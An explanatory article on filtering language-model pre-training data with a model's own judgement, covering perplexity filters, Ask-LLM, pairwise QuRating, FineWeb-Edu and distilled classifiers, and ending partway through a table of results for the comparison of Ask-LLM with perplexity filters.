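# Using a language model's own judgement to filter its training data, and whether such filters can support self-improvement

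## Pre-training data, quality filters and perplexity

A large language model is a neural network that learns by predicting text. It gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, the first and largest stage of its training, in which it goes through an enormous corpus and adjusts its internal weights to get slightly better at predicting each next piece of text. The corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents or more, too many for people to read beforehand, so developers rely on automatic filters to decide what goes in. In one kind of filter, which has spread quickly since about 2024, an existing language model reads a document and answers a question about whether a new model should learn from it, and the answer determines whether the document stays.

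Using a language model's own judgement to filter its training data is an alternative to older filters, which select text by simple rules, by a statistic called perplexity, or by resemblance to sources such as Wikipedia. Its merits are hard to assess without some knowledge of these older filters.

### From the web to a corpus

Language models take in text as tokens. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) defines a token as the smallest unit of data for a language model. A token is most often a word or a piece of a word, but it can be a single character, depending on the tokenizer, the program that splits up the text. A document in a web corpus is usually the text of one web page.

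Much of the web text in pre-training corpora comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and offers its archive for free. It publishes a new crawl roughly every month. According to Common Crawl, the October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages and 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content.

Very little raw web text is fit to train on. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, for *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced the T5 models. They started with Common Crawl's text for April 2019 and found that most of it was gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicated passages rather than natural language. They filtered it with crude rules. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop or question mark, and removed pages that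 had fewer than five sentences, a word from a public list of obscenities, or a curly bracket, which is common in program code but rare in prose.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) reported that C4's cleaning rules cut the English text from 1.1 billion documents and 1.4 trillion tokens to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. (Other papers put C4 at 184 billion tokens; the count depends on the tokenizer.) The obscenity list alone removed about 30 million documents and a fifth of the tokens that the other rules had kept. They also showed that the list disproportionately removed text from and about minorities.

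Training data is filtered because junk wastes computation and takes up part of a network's capacity. Simple rules, such as counting sentences, remove the worst of it with little computation, but they measure only surface features of a page. They can't separate a clear explanation of photosynthesis from a fluent advertisement for vitamins.

A quality filter is any rule or model that decides which documents enter the corpus. Albalak and colleagues split each filter into two parts, a function that gives each document a number and a mechanism that uses the numbers to decide which documents to keep. The split matters because two filters can compute the same number and use it in opposite ways. The sampling rate is the share of the original corpus that the filter keeps, so a filter that keeps 20 billion tokens out of 100 billion has a sampling rate of 20%.

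### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprised a language model is by a text. At each point in a document the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. One of those tokens does come next, and the probability that the model had given it shows how well the model anticipated the text. Perplexity gathers these probabilities into a single number. For a document of *N* tokens,

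$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign makes the average positive, and the exponential undoes the logarithm.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 1.386, which average 1.04, and the perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 2.83. Equivalently, the product of the four probabilities is 1/64, and the fourth root of 64 is about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity would be 1, the minimum, for a model that predicted every token with certainty, and 50,000 for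 one that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000.

Because the formula averages over tokens, perplexity is roughly comparable between long and short documents. But it depends on the model as well as the text. A court judgment may have low perplexity under a model trained on thousands of them and high perplexity under one trained on recipes.

### Filters that use perplexity

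Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) used this dependence on the model in *CCNet*. They trained small language models on Wikipedia, one for each of 48 languages, and used them to measure the perplexity of web pages. The models were fast because they predicted each token from only the four before it. Low perplexity indicated that a page resembled Wikipedia, which the team took as a sign of quality. They divided each language's pages into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail, from lowest perplexity to highest.

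Wenzek and colleagues checked the ordering by training word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words, on each part of the English text. On a standard test of analogies, the embeddings from the head scored 77.9, those from the middle 74.2 and those from the tail 62.0. The researchers still kept all three parts, because the tail held plenty of valid text whose vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's, such as conversational blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums, and they thought some of it could be useful.

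Later corpus builders cut the high-perplexity pages. *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) describes keeping the pages with the lowest perplexity as arguably the most used way to score pre-training text. This method assumes that text which is easy to predict is good to learn from.

Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption directly in *When Less is More*. They took 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had already passed rule-based cleaning and measured its perplexity with reference models, separate language models used only for this scoring. The largest had 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. For each set of scores, they kept 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the text from the bottom, middle or top of the perplexity range. They then trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on each selection.

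Text from the middle of the perplexity range worked best, and text with the lowest perplexity worked worst. With the 52-billion-parameter reference model, training on the middle half of the corpus gave a result 0.97% better than training on all of it, and the middle 30% did nearly as well. With larger reference models, the middle selections gave better results and the lowest-perplexity selections gave worse ones.

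A page that repeats one phrase endlessly has low perplexity because it is very easy to predict, but a model learns almost nothing from it. Sachdeva and colleagues found that a detailed page about an art installation in Manchester had high perplexity, probably because it combined words in uncommon but valid ways.

The gain of one per cent seems less reliable than the finding about the lowest band. Marion and colleagues measured success mainly by the new models' perplexity on held-out text from the same crawl, which may favour selections that resemble the crawl as a whole. When they tested models on six language-understanding tasks, no pruning method was best on all of them.

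The middle-band filter is still in use. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) use as their main baseline a version that discards the documents whose perplexity is farthest from the median in either direction. It took 216 hours of GPU time to filter a corpus of 6 billion tokens. Their own filter, which uses word frequencies instead of a language model, took a quarter of an hour and led to better average results on 20 benchmarks. Because "the perplexity filter" can mean either the middle-band version or the one that keeps the lowest-perplexity documents, a new method reported to beat it may have beaten only the version that Marion and colleagues found weakest.

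### Classifiers that look for Wikipedia and books

The other older kind of filter uses a classifier instead of text prediction. Its builders collect a reference corpus of text they trust, add a sample of ordinary web pages, and train the classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier then scores every page on the web by how much it resembles the reference corpus.

What a quality filter keeps depends mostly on the choice of reference corpus. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of web pages, as the reference for GPT-3. Google used Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites for PaLM and GLaM, and Meta used pages that Wikipedia cites for LLaMA. OpenAI also randomized the selection for GPT-3 so that a page with a low score occasionally got through, which kept some good text that didn't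 resemble any of the reference sources.

Longpre and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on corpora filtered with the PaLM and GLaM classifier. Removing the low-scoring documents improved results on the tasks they tested, even though it left less training text. It also made the models more likely to generate toxic text. Most people would not expect this of a quality filter, but the team calls a document high-quality if the classifier marks it as such, regardless of what a human reader would think of it.

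Such classifiers are still used because they need little computation. They typically run on fastText, a simple program that classifies text by its words and short word sequences. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a family of small models for phones and similar devices, uses a fastText classifier instead of one based on a large language model because it needs far less computation. But fastText classifiers now often reflect a language model's judgement. In *MiniCPM4*, the examples of good text used to train the classifier included documents that a language model had scored highly.

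### Whose judgement it is

Filtering by a language model's opinion of a document is newer. In Ask-LLM, a method from Sachdeva and colleagues, a language model (the judge) reads a document and answers whether it would be informative for pre-training. People often describe this as a model filtering its own training data, a phrase that covers three quite different relations between the judge and the model being trained.

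Taken literally, a model's "own judgement" is that of the model being trained. In pre-training, that model would have to assess documents before it had learned much from any, and models normally gain the ability to answer questions about a document at a later stage of training. There is a little evidence on how early a useful signal appears, but it concerns perplexity, not opinions. Marion and colleagues scored text with small reference models that had completed 14% or 55% of a training run. The scores at 14% were too crude to be useful, while those at 55% worked about as well as a finished model's. The scoring model and the learning model were still separate networks. Methods that prune data during training exist, but Marion and colleagues filtered once, beforehand.

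More often, the judge is an earlier or larger model from the same family. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's engineers wrote down what they wanted from a document and had the chat version of Llama 2 decide whether web pages met the description. They then trained a much smaller network on the answers and used it to score documents for Llama 3. Ask-LLM similarly uses Flan-T5 models, which are T5 models further trained to follow instructions, to choose text for new T5 models. The original T5 was trained on C4, the same corpus that the Flan-T5 models were filtering.

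The judge can also be a different model from the one being trained, usually a stronger one. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes an Arabic model, used Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model with 72 billion parameters, to grade 100,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and then trained a classifier on the grades. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of French and English models, likewise trained a small classifier on 500,000 documents that a language model had labelled as low, medium or high in quality. In *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to label individual lines in 20,000 documents, and then trained models of the much older GPT-2 design on the filtered text. Despite the similar names, GPT-4o mini is so much more capable than GPT-2 that it counts as an outside judge for most purposes.

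Most published work filters the data with either a relative of the model being trained or an outsider. The difference matters for claims about self-improvement. If a strong outsider selects the text and the new model does well, the gain may come from the outsider's abilities, so the result is weak evidence of what a model could do for itself. A relative of the same size or smaller is a much better test. Self-curation is the narrower case in which the model that will learn from the data, or an earlier model in its line, selects it.

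### Human text and model-written text

Who wrote the text that the judge sorts matters just as much. Someone who knew about the Manchester installation wrote the page about it. If the judge keeps that page, the new model can learn its details even if they were new to the judge, which only had to classify the page as worth keeping. If the judge makes a mistake, the corpus loses a good page or gains a poor one.

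Now suppose that a language model wrote the page. The details may be correct or invented, and a judge with no information about the installation has little basis for telling which. Because any information in the page came from the model that wrote it, the judge has to separate that model's sound output from its errors, not just find what somebody already knew. It may have to do so without any information that the writing model lacked. Success at choosing among human documents is weak evidence that a judge can do this.

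The real web already mixes human and machine-generated text. The site that contributed the most tokens to C4 was Google's patent archive, which includes machine translations into English. Dodge and colleagues found that more than a tenth of the patents in the corpus came from offices that require a language other than English. This is an upper bound on the translated share, since some of those offices also accept English versions. They expected the share of machine-generated text to grow in later crawls. However, C4 dates from April 2019, long before chatbots were widely used, so the text in experiments that filter it is overwhelmingly human writing.

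Ask-LLM was one of those experiments, and its success led Sachdeva and colleagues to suggest that a filter of this kind might counteract model collapse, in which successive generations of models tend to get worse as they train on the output of earlier ones. Can a language model's judgement of text stop that decline, and if so, could it also make each generation better than the one before?

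## How a model's opinion of a document becomes a filter

A filter needs a score for each document so that a developer can rank the corpus or set a cut-off. There are three main ways to get this score from a language model: measure the probability that it answers "yes" to a question about the document, have it compare documents in pairs, or have it award points against a list of criteria. A large model is usually too slow to score a whole corpus, so most developers then train a smaller model to predict its scores.

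### The Ask-LLM prompt and score

Sachdeva and colleagues released Ask-LLM in February 2024, and a revised version of the paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Both versions use the same prompt, which contains the document between two rows of hash marks, followed by the question of whether this text contains "informative signal for pre-training a large-language model". The prompt then defines an informative text as one that is well formatted, contains some usable knowledge of the world, and has no harmful, racist or sexist content. It ends with two options, yes and no.

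The judge has to answer a question about the document instead of continuing it, so the team used models that had been further trained to follow instructions. These were five sizes of Flan-T5 and, in the revised paper, also a 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma.

The judge doesn't need to write out its answer. At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw number, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The quality score of a document *x* is the probability of the token "yes" directly after the prompt:

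$$s(x) = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{prompt}(x)) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

where *z* with the subscript *v* is the logit of token *v*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that "yes" has a logit of 2.0, "no" has a logit of 0.5, and every other token is so improbable that we can ignore it. Then *e* to the power 2.0 is 7.39, *e* to the power 0.5 is 1.65, and the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82.

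The program scores every document, sorts the documents by score, and keeps the *k* highest, where *k* depends on the sampling rate. Sachdeva and colleagues kept 10, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of C4. At 10%, about 18 billion of the 184 billion tokens remained, and models trained on them still did better than models trained on the whole corpus.

The rule uses only the order of the scores, so a document that scores 0.82 stays only if it ranks in the top 10%. A judge that gives nearly every page a high score can still make a good filter, as long as it scores the better pages higher.

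A perplexity filter uses the probabilities of the document's own tokens. Ask-LLM instead uses the document as context and the probability of a single token after it, "yes". A page that repeats one phrase is easy to predict, but that should not by itself make "yes" more likely.

The prompt combines formatting, knowledge and harmlessness in one question, so the score can't show which of them raised or lowered it. A garbled forum post with rare advice on repairing a pump might get the same score as a tidy history page that quotes a racist speech. A developer who wanted to be more lenient about formatting and stricter about harm would have to rewrite the prompt and rescore the whole corpus.

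The definition also does not mention truth, except perhaps by implication in the phrase about usable knowledge. Some later prompts do. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) describes a system in which AI develops its own procedures for cleaning data, and includes a prompt that defines good pre-training text as natural, informative, accurate, clean and safe. The model uses this list to find faults in samples of text instead of scoring them, but including "accurate" in the prompt does not give it a way to check facts.

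### A probability instead of a grade

Sachdeva and colleagues found that numeric grades, such as 1 to 10, and rating scales were poorly calibrated unless the prompt explained in detail what earned each grade. Labels for borderline documents were noisy, and the grades bunched together, which made it hard to use them to select documents.

Bunched scores are a problem when a developer wants to keep a fixed share of the corpus. If a judge gives 60% of the corpus a 7 and 30% an 8, a developer who wants to keep the best 20% has to pick at random among the 8s. A probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so there are few ties and the developer can cut the ranking almost anywhere. A probability also records the judge's uncertainty. When "yes" and "no" are about equally likely, a written answer gives only one of them, but the probability of "yes" stays near 0.5.

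Sachdeva and colleagues did not publish a systematic comparison of prompts, so their case for the yes-or-no format rests partly on their experience with the alternatives. They also cite earlier work in which turning a grading task into a token-probability task improved calibration.

Another problem with grades is that a threshold that works with one judge may not work with another. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) compared scores based on three models' ratings and found that a threshold of 3 kept the most text with Gemma-3-27B, less with Llama-3.3-70B, and the least with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Yet the three sets of scores put documents in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be identical order. Keeping a fixed share of documents from the top of the ranking, as Ask-LLM does, avoids the problem.

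### Comparing documents in pairs

It is often easier to tell which of two texts is better than to give each a score. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to training data by giving GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, two texts at a time and asking which had more of a certain quality. They asked separately about writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader would need. Each document ends up with four scores, which avoids the mixture of qualities in the Ask-LLM prompt.

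To test whether comparison was easier than grading, the team ranked ten documents by writing style, then had the model rank them by comparing pairs and by grading each document from 1 to 10. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree about every pair of documents and −1 when they disagree about every pair. Tau was 0.79 for the comparisons and 0.61 for the grades. Ignoring ties, the comparisons disagreed with the team's ranking on about five of the 45 pairs, and the grades on about nine. Ten documents and one quality are too little to establish a general rule, and the judge is now an old model.

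Clear-cut cases were much easier to judge. For each question, the researchers collected 40 documents that plainly had the quality and 40 that plainly lacked it, giving 1,600 pairs. The judge's choices matched the researchers' labels on 92% of the pairs for facts and trivia, and on more than 97% for the other three questions.

Comparisons do not yet rank a corpus. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, far too many to judge. Wettig and colleagues therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns the results of contests into ratings. It gives each text a rating *s* and assumes that the probability of B beating A depends only on the difference between their ratings:

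$$P(B \succ A) = \sigma(s_B - s_A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_B - s_A)}}$$

Two texts with equal ratings each have a 0.5 probability of winning. If B's rating is 1.5 higher than A's, B wins with a probability of about 0.82. The Ask-LLM example gave the same number because a softmax over two options also depends only on the difference between their scores, which was 2.0 minus 0.5 in that example. The options in Ask-LLM are the answers "yes" and "no" about one document, while here they are two documents.

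In its classical form, the model has a separate rating for each competitor and can't rate one that has never competed. Wettig and colleagues instead trained a network with 1.3 billion parameters, the QuRater, to produce a rating from the text itself. For a pair in which the judge preferred B with confidence *p*, training minimizes

$$L = -p \log \sigma(s_B - s_A) - (1-p)\log \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

This loss is smallest when the probability implied by the two ratings equals *p*. If the judge's confidence in B is 0.9, for example, the best difference between the ratings is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If the confidence is 0.5, the best difference is zero.

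The judge compared 250,000 pairs of excerpts for each question, with each excerpt at most 512 tokens long. Language models tend to favour a text because of its position in the prompt, so the team presented each pair in both orders. They also averaged several sampled answers to get *p*. Once trained, QuRater correctly predicted the judge's preference in over 93% of held-out comparisons. It then rated a corpus of 260 billion tokens, one document at a time.

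Wettig and colleagues also changed the selection rule. Instead of always keeping the highest-rated documents, they drew documents at random, without replacement, with probabilities that rise with the rating:

$$p(d_i) \propto \exp\left(\frac{s_i}{\tau}\right)$$

The temperature τ controls how strongly the ratings affect selection. As it approaches zero, the rule becomes the top-*k* selection of Ask-LLM, and when it is very large, selection is close to random. If two documents' ratings differ by 1.5, the higher-rated one is about 20 times as likely to be drawn first at a temperature of 0.5, but only about twice as likely at a temperature of 2.

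The team used this rule to choose 30 billion tokens and trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on them. Models trained on only the top-rated documents did very well on some tasks and worse on others. A temperature of 2 gave more even results, presumably because it preserved more variety. Selecting for educational value, the best criterion, improved results on ten tasks by an average of 1.8% over random selection, about as much as training for 50% more steps. Selecting for writing style gave the lowest perplexity on held-out text but little improvement on the tasks. The question put to the judge therefore affects what the new model will be good at.

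*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) combines pairwise comparison with a method much like Ask-LLM's. The researchers' prompt ends with a choice between A and B, and they read the probabilities of these two tokens instead of sampling many answers. In a trial on 500 samples, the result differed from the repeated-sampling estimate by less than 0.03 on average and took one-twentieth as many calls to the judge. They also divided educational value into narrower criteria, including factual accuracy, clear structure, ability to hold a learner's interest, and suitability for primary or secondary pupils. A single educational score would not distinguish an engaging page with factual errors from a correct one that a beginner couldn't follow.

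### Who writes the criteria

In all of these methods, a researcher decides what "good" means and writes it into a prompt. *CritiQ* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tried to derive the criteria from human choices instead. Human experts in code, mathematics and logic picked the better text in 25 or 30 pairs per field. The team drew its starting criteria from 342 that it had extracted from papers about datasets. Qwen2.5-72B then judged the same pairs by one criterion at a time, and a majority vote across the criteria decided which text was better. GPT-4o replaced the criteria that often led to the wrong choice and reworded those that sometimes did.

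The team tested the new criteria on other pairs. When Qwen chose the better text without a criterion, it agreed with people 76% of the time, averaged over the three fields. Agreement was 79% with QuRating's question on educational value, 62% with its question on writing style, and 87% with the new criteria. On mathematics, QuRating's question about facts and trivia produced only 44% agreement, which is below chance. These figures are probably too high for all the methods, because the test included only pairs on which all three human annotators agreed.

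Guo and colleagues then had the Qwen judges label 25,000 pairs in each field and used their labels to train a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer with the Bradley–Terry model. The scorer agreed with people 90% of the time, slightly more often than the much larger judges did. This may be because the judges' errors were partly random and averaged out over thousands of examples. If so, the scorer would still inherit any consistent errors the judges made.

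### FineWeb-Edu, from rubric to threshold

The best-documented filter of this kind produced FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of educational web pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the team cleaned 96 Common Crawl snapshots with rules to make FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and then used a language model's judgement to select the educational pages.

The judge was Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters. It scored 460,000 randomly chosen pages from one snapshot on an additive scale from 0 to 5, awarding one point for each further condition a page met. A page that touches on education but is superficial or disorganized can earn two points. The third point is for a coherent page that introduces ideas relevant to a school curriculum, and the fourth is for one that resembles a textbook chapter, with little irrelevant material. The fifth is for outstanding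 teaching material at primary or grade-school level. The judge then explained its total in up to 100 words and stated the score.

The team tried several formats and found that this one worked best, because the judge could consider each criterion in turn instead of choosing a grade in one go. This fits with the findings of Sachdeva and colleagues, who had made an exception for rubrics with detailed criteria. The team emphasised school-level material because they feared the judge would otherwise favour highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of scientific papers.

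FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens amount to some 22 billion pages of the usual length, so the judge had scored about one page in 50,000. To score the rest, the team trained a distilled classifier, a small model that needs little compute and imitates the judge's scores. In this classifier, an existing embedding model turned each page into a list of numbers representing its content, and a linear regression turned those numbers into a score. The team trained only the regression, using Llama's scores for 410,000 pages, and kept the other 50,000 scored pages for testing.

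They rounded the classifier's output to a whole number and kept pages that scored at least 3. On the test pages, this decision had an F1 score of 82%. The F1 score combines the share of pages kept by the classifier that Llama would also have kept with the share of pages Llama would have kept that the classifier found. Since Llama's scores served as the correct answers, the 82% measures only how well the classifier matched Llama. If Llama regularly overrated a certain kind of page, a classifier that did the same would count as accurate.

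The team chose the threshold, by contrast, by testing models trained on the filtered text. It built a corpus at each of several thresholds and trained a model of 1.71 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. A threshold of 3 gave the best balance between performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning and performance on other tests. It reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. In a longer run of 350 billion tokens, filtering raised the score on MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, which has school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

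### How much the small classifier loses

Distillation works only if the small model can learn the judge's standard. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection AI, compares fastText with the company's own small classifier, both trained on the same labels from a language-model judge. The probability of scoring a page the judge would keep above one it would reject was 0.85 for fastText and 0.95 for the company's classifier, where 0.5 is chance.

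*Beam Model Technical Report* also tests two public classifiers on the same pages. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 0.66, and the fastText classifier from DCLM, an open project on data curation, scored 0.60. This test favours the company's own classifiers, which learned from the same judge that supplied the answers. The FineWeb-Edu classifier had a different aim, finding school material. A comparison of models trained on the selected text is more convincing. To reach the same result on general web text, training on text ranked by the DCLM classifier would have needed about 1.35 times as much computation as training on text ranked by the company's own.

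*MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish model, uses a slower, more accurate classifier to label training data for a fast one. The first fastText classifier, trained on about 6,000 documents that a language model had graded from 0 to 5, chose the right grade only 54% of the time. A larger BERT-type network trained on the same grades was right 71% of the time but could process only about 97 documents a second. BERT's decisions to keep or discard about 480,000 documents were then used to train a new fastText classifier, which agreed with BERT on 94.4% of new documents and processed about 8,880 a second. The 94.4% isn't comparable with the 54%, because keeping or discarding is an easier task than choosing among six grades. It also doesn't show how often the new classifier would agree with the language model, since that classifier was trained on BERT's decisions and not on the language model's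 own grades.

### Filters in production

Meta's filter for Llama 3, which used Llama 2 as the judge, also worked by distillation. Henriksson and colleagues complain that the published details are vague, which is common for commercial models. Google used a variant of Ask-LLM for its Gemma 3 models. According to Sachdeva and colleagues, the Gemma team re-weighted the pre-training corpus so that low-quality text appeared less often. Re-weighting is gentler than a cut-off because a document with a mediocre score can stay in the corpus but appear less often than a better one.

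Other pipelines combine a judge's labels with different evidence of quality. To build its corpus, *GneissWeb* (2025) trained a fastText classifier on 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half bad. The good examples were a mix of synthetic text and pages that a language model had marked as highly educational. *GneissWeb* used this classifier alongside the one from DCLM.

Reflection AI's pipeline for Beam, an open-weight model released in November 2026, uses judges at two stages. At the first, a judge grades a sample of a few thousand documents in each field from 0 to 4, and the team uses the grades to find good simple rules. *Beam Model Technical Report* defines the efficiency of a rule as

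$$e(F) = \frac{\bar{q}_{\text{keep}} - \bar{q}}{r}$$

where the numerator is the rise in the average grade of the text when the rule is applied, and *r* is the share of tokens that the rule removes. Suppose the average grade is 1.5. A rule that removes 20% of the text and raises the average to 1.8 has an efficiency of 1.5, while one that removes 5% and raises it to 1.6 has an efficiency of 2. Removing text at random has an expected efficiency of zero. The team searched through many possible rules, looked at what the best candidates would remove, and repeated the process until further rules gained too little. Here the judge's opinion ends up in ordinary rules about surface features, which cost almost nothing to run.

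At the second stage, a stronger judge decides whether to keep or reject each of several hundred thousand documents, and the classifier learns from these decisions. The team oversampled rare formats and pages that an earlier classifier had given middling or high scores, presumably because most random web pages are too poor to help a classifier much in telling good pages from very good ones.

The classifier then sorts English web text into twenty tiers with equal numbers of tokens. Reflection AI kept the top nine, or 45% of the text, and repeated the best of it up to about twice. This schedule was about 10% more compute-efficient than sampling evenly.

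### Filtering lines instead of documents

A good article often comes with a cookie notice, a menu and a list of links, but a document filter has to accept or reject the whole page. Henriksson and colleagues built FinerWeb-10BT to work on single lines instead. They gave GPT-4o mini up to 15 consecutive lines at a time for context and had it mark each line as clean or describe what was wrong with it.

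The model labelled 328,472 lines, inventing 547 labels as it went. The researchers discarded labels that occurred only once or mostly covered good text, and grouped the rest with the help of another OpenAI model. The final scheme had eight categories for poor text, such as spam, contact details and navigation menus, and one for clean text, which held 86% of the lines. A small classifier trained on these labels then processed 15 million documents. GPT-2 models trained on the filtered text did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, even with up to 25% less data.

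Two people checked the model's labels on 726 lines. Their agreement with the model on whether a line was clean, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This may overstate their agreement, because they saw the model's label before judging it. The scheme also treats program code as poor text, because the researchers wanted continuous English prose. A developer training a model to write software would need to treat code as good text.

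### What scoring costs

Sachdeva and colleagues report that scoring C4 took 10 accelerator-hours with the T5-XL-sized judge, and that training T5-Large took 24. With the selected text, they estimate conservatively, training could be 44% shorter without any loss of performance. The total cost of one filtered run is then

$$0.56 \times 24 + 10 = 23.44$$

accelerator-hours, against 24 without the filter. The saving is about 2%.

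The scores can be reused, however, and each further run saves 10.56 hours. Including scoring, two runs take 36.88 hours instead of 48, and ten take 144.4 instead of 240, which is 40% less. The largest judge, T5-XXL, took 49 hours to score the corpus, and the smallest took 0.24. If T5-XXL also shortened training by 44%, it would save time overall only from the fifth run onward.

The absolute figures look too low for single chips. Training a model of 800 million parameters on 524 billion tokens would take well over a thousand hours on one of the TPU v5e chips that the team used, so the hours probably refer to a large group of chips. The comparison depends only on the ratio between scoring and training, which agrees with a common rule of thumb. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on a token takes about six. For a judge with *J* parameters that reads *C* tokens,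 and a new model with *M* parameters that trains on *T* tokens,

$$\frac{\text{scoring cost}}{\text{training cost}} \approx \frac{2JC}{6MT} = \frac{JC}{3MT}$$

With a judge of 3 billion parameters, the 184 billion tokens of C4, and the training run above, the ratio is 0.44. The reported figures give 10/24, or 0.42.

The formula shows why large corpora need distilled classifiers. Llama-3-70B would have needed about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations to read all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, or nearly 600,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip at its theoretical top speed. The distilled classifier took 6,000 H100 hours. The QuRater, which is larger, took 520 hours for 260 billion tokens, about five times as much per token. *MiniCPM4* reports that fastText needs even less computation and can process 15 trillion tokens in under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 ordinary processors and no GPUs.

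Reuse is also limited because each score applies to a particular document and prompt, so a new crawl or a new definition of quality requires new scores. A distilled classifier can score the new crawl, but a new definition requires new labels from the judge. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest first applying filters that use less compute, so that the judge scores only the remaining documents.

When a model judges its own training data, the compute needed for scoring, relative to training, depends heavily on the fraction of documents kept. If the judge is the same size as the new model, and the new model trains once on every document scored, scoring adds a third to the training compute. If the new model instead trains once on only the tenth of the documents that the judge keeps, scoring takes more than three times as much compute as training.

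## Experiments comparing model judgement with perplexity filters

A language model judge needs far more computation than most other filters, so it is worth using only if it selects better text than they do. The usual alternative is a perplexity filter. In the most detailed comparison of the two, Sachdeva and colleagues found that their judge, Ask-LLM, did much better. A few months later, another team tested its own version of Ask-LLM and found it slightly worse than a perplexity filter. The results conflict because the two teams used different perplexity filters, and the one Sachdeva and colleagues used did worse than choosing documents at random.

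### The Ask-LLM experiment

Sachdeva and colleagues trained T5-Small (60 million parameters) and T5-Large (800 million) from scratch on selections from C4. The 2026 version of their paper compares 22 ways of choosing the text. Ten are perplexity filters, which use either finished T5 models of five sizes or T5-Large at five points in its training. Six are Ask-LLM filters with different judges. Three others are random sampling, a quality classifier that selects text resembling Wikipedia and books, and DSIR, which selects similar text by comparing the frequencies of words and word pairs. The last three select for variety instead of quality. Testing each method at five sampling rates, from 10 to 80%, and with both model sizes took 220 pre-training runs.

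Every model trained on 524 billion tokens, regardless of the size of its selection. C4 has 184 billion tokens, so a model trained on the whole corpus made 2.8 passes over it, while a model trained on a tenth of it made 28 passes over the same documents. The experiment compares selections for a fixed amount of training, so the only disadvantage of a small selection is repetition.

The team then fine-tuned each model, training it further on examples of a task, and tested it on 111 tasks. These included the language-understanding tests in GLUE and SuperGLUE, summarizing news articles, and answering questions about short passages. For the remaining tests, the team first fine-tuned the models on Flan, a large collection of instructions with answers, then tested them on the exam questions of MMLU, a set of difficult tasks called BBH, and several tests of reasoning and question answering.

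To sum up so many scores, the 2026 version converts them to an effective model size. This is the size that a T5 model trained on all of C4 would need in order to do as well. For each group of tests, the team took the scores of four ordinary T5 models, from Small to XL, and fitted the curve

$$\text{size} = A + \exp(B + C \cdot P)$$

where *P* is the score and *A*, *B* and *C* are constants. The curve turns a filtered model's score into a size for each group, and the median over the groups is the effective size. Suppose that *A* is zero and *C* is 0.1. Each extra point then multiplies the size by about 1.1, and seven extra points double it.

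Effective sizes are rough estimates because the three constants are fitted to only four models. Where large and small models score nearly the same, a difference of a fraction of a point can change the effective size by hundreds of millions of parameters.

The results below are for T5-Large. Every model except the one in the first row trained on a tenth of C4. Density, one of the variety methods, favours documents that have few others like them in the corpus. Prototypes removes the most typical document in each cluster of similar ones.

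| Text used | Effective size | GLUE | SuperGLUE | MMLU | BBH | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 800M | 88.2 | 82.5 | 40.7 | 33.6 | 73.0 |
| Random sample | 713M | 88.4 | 82.3 | 41.8 | 33.6 | 71.5 |
| Density | 802M | 88.0 | 80.5 | 42.6 | 35.5 | 70.6 |
| Prototypes | 423M | 87.7 | 80.5 | 36.7 | 33.0 | 66.0 |
| Perplexity (T5-Small) | 301M | 87.6 | 80.2 | 36.8 | 33.8 | 60.9 |
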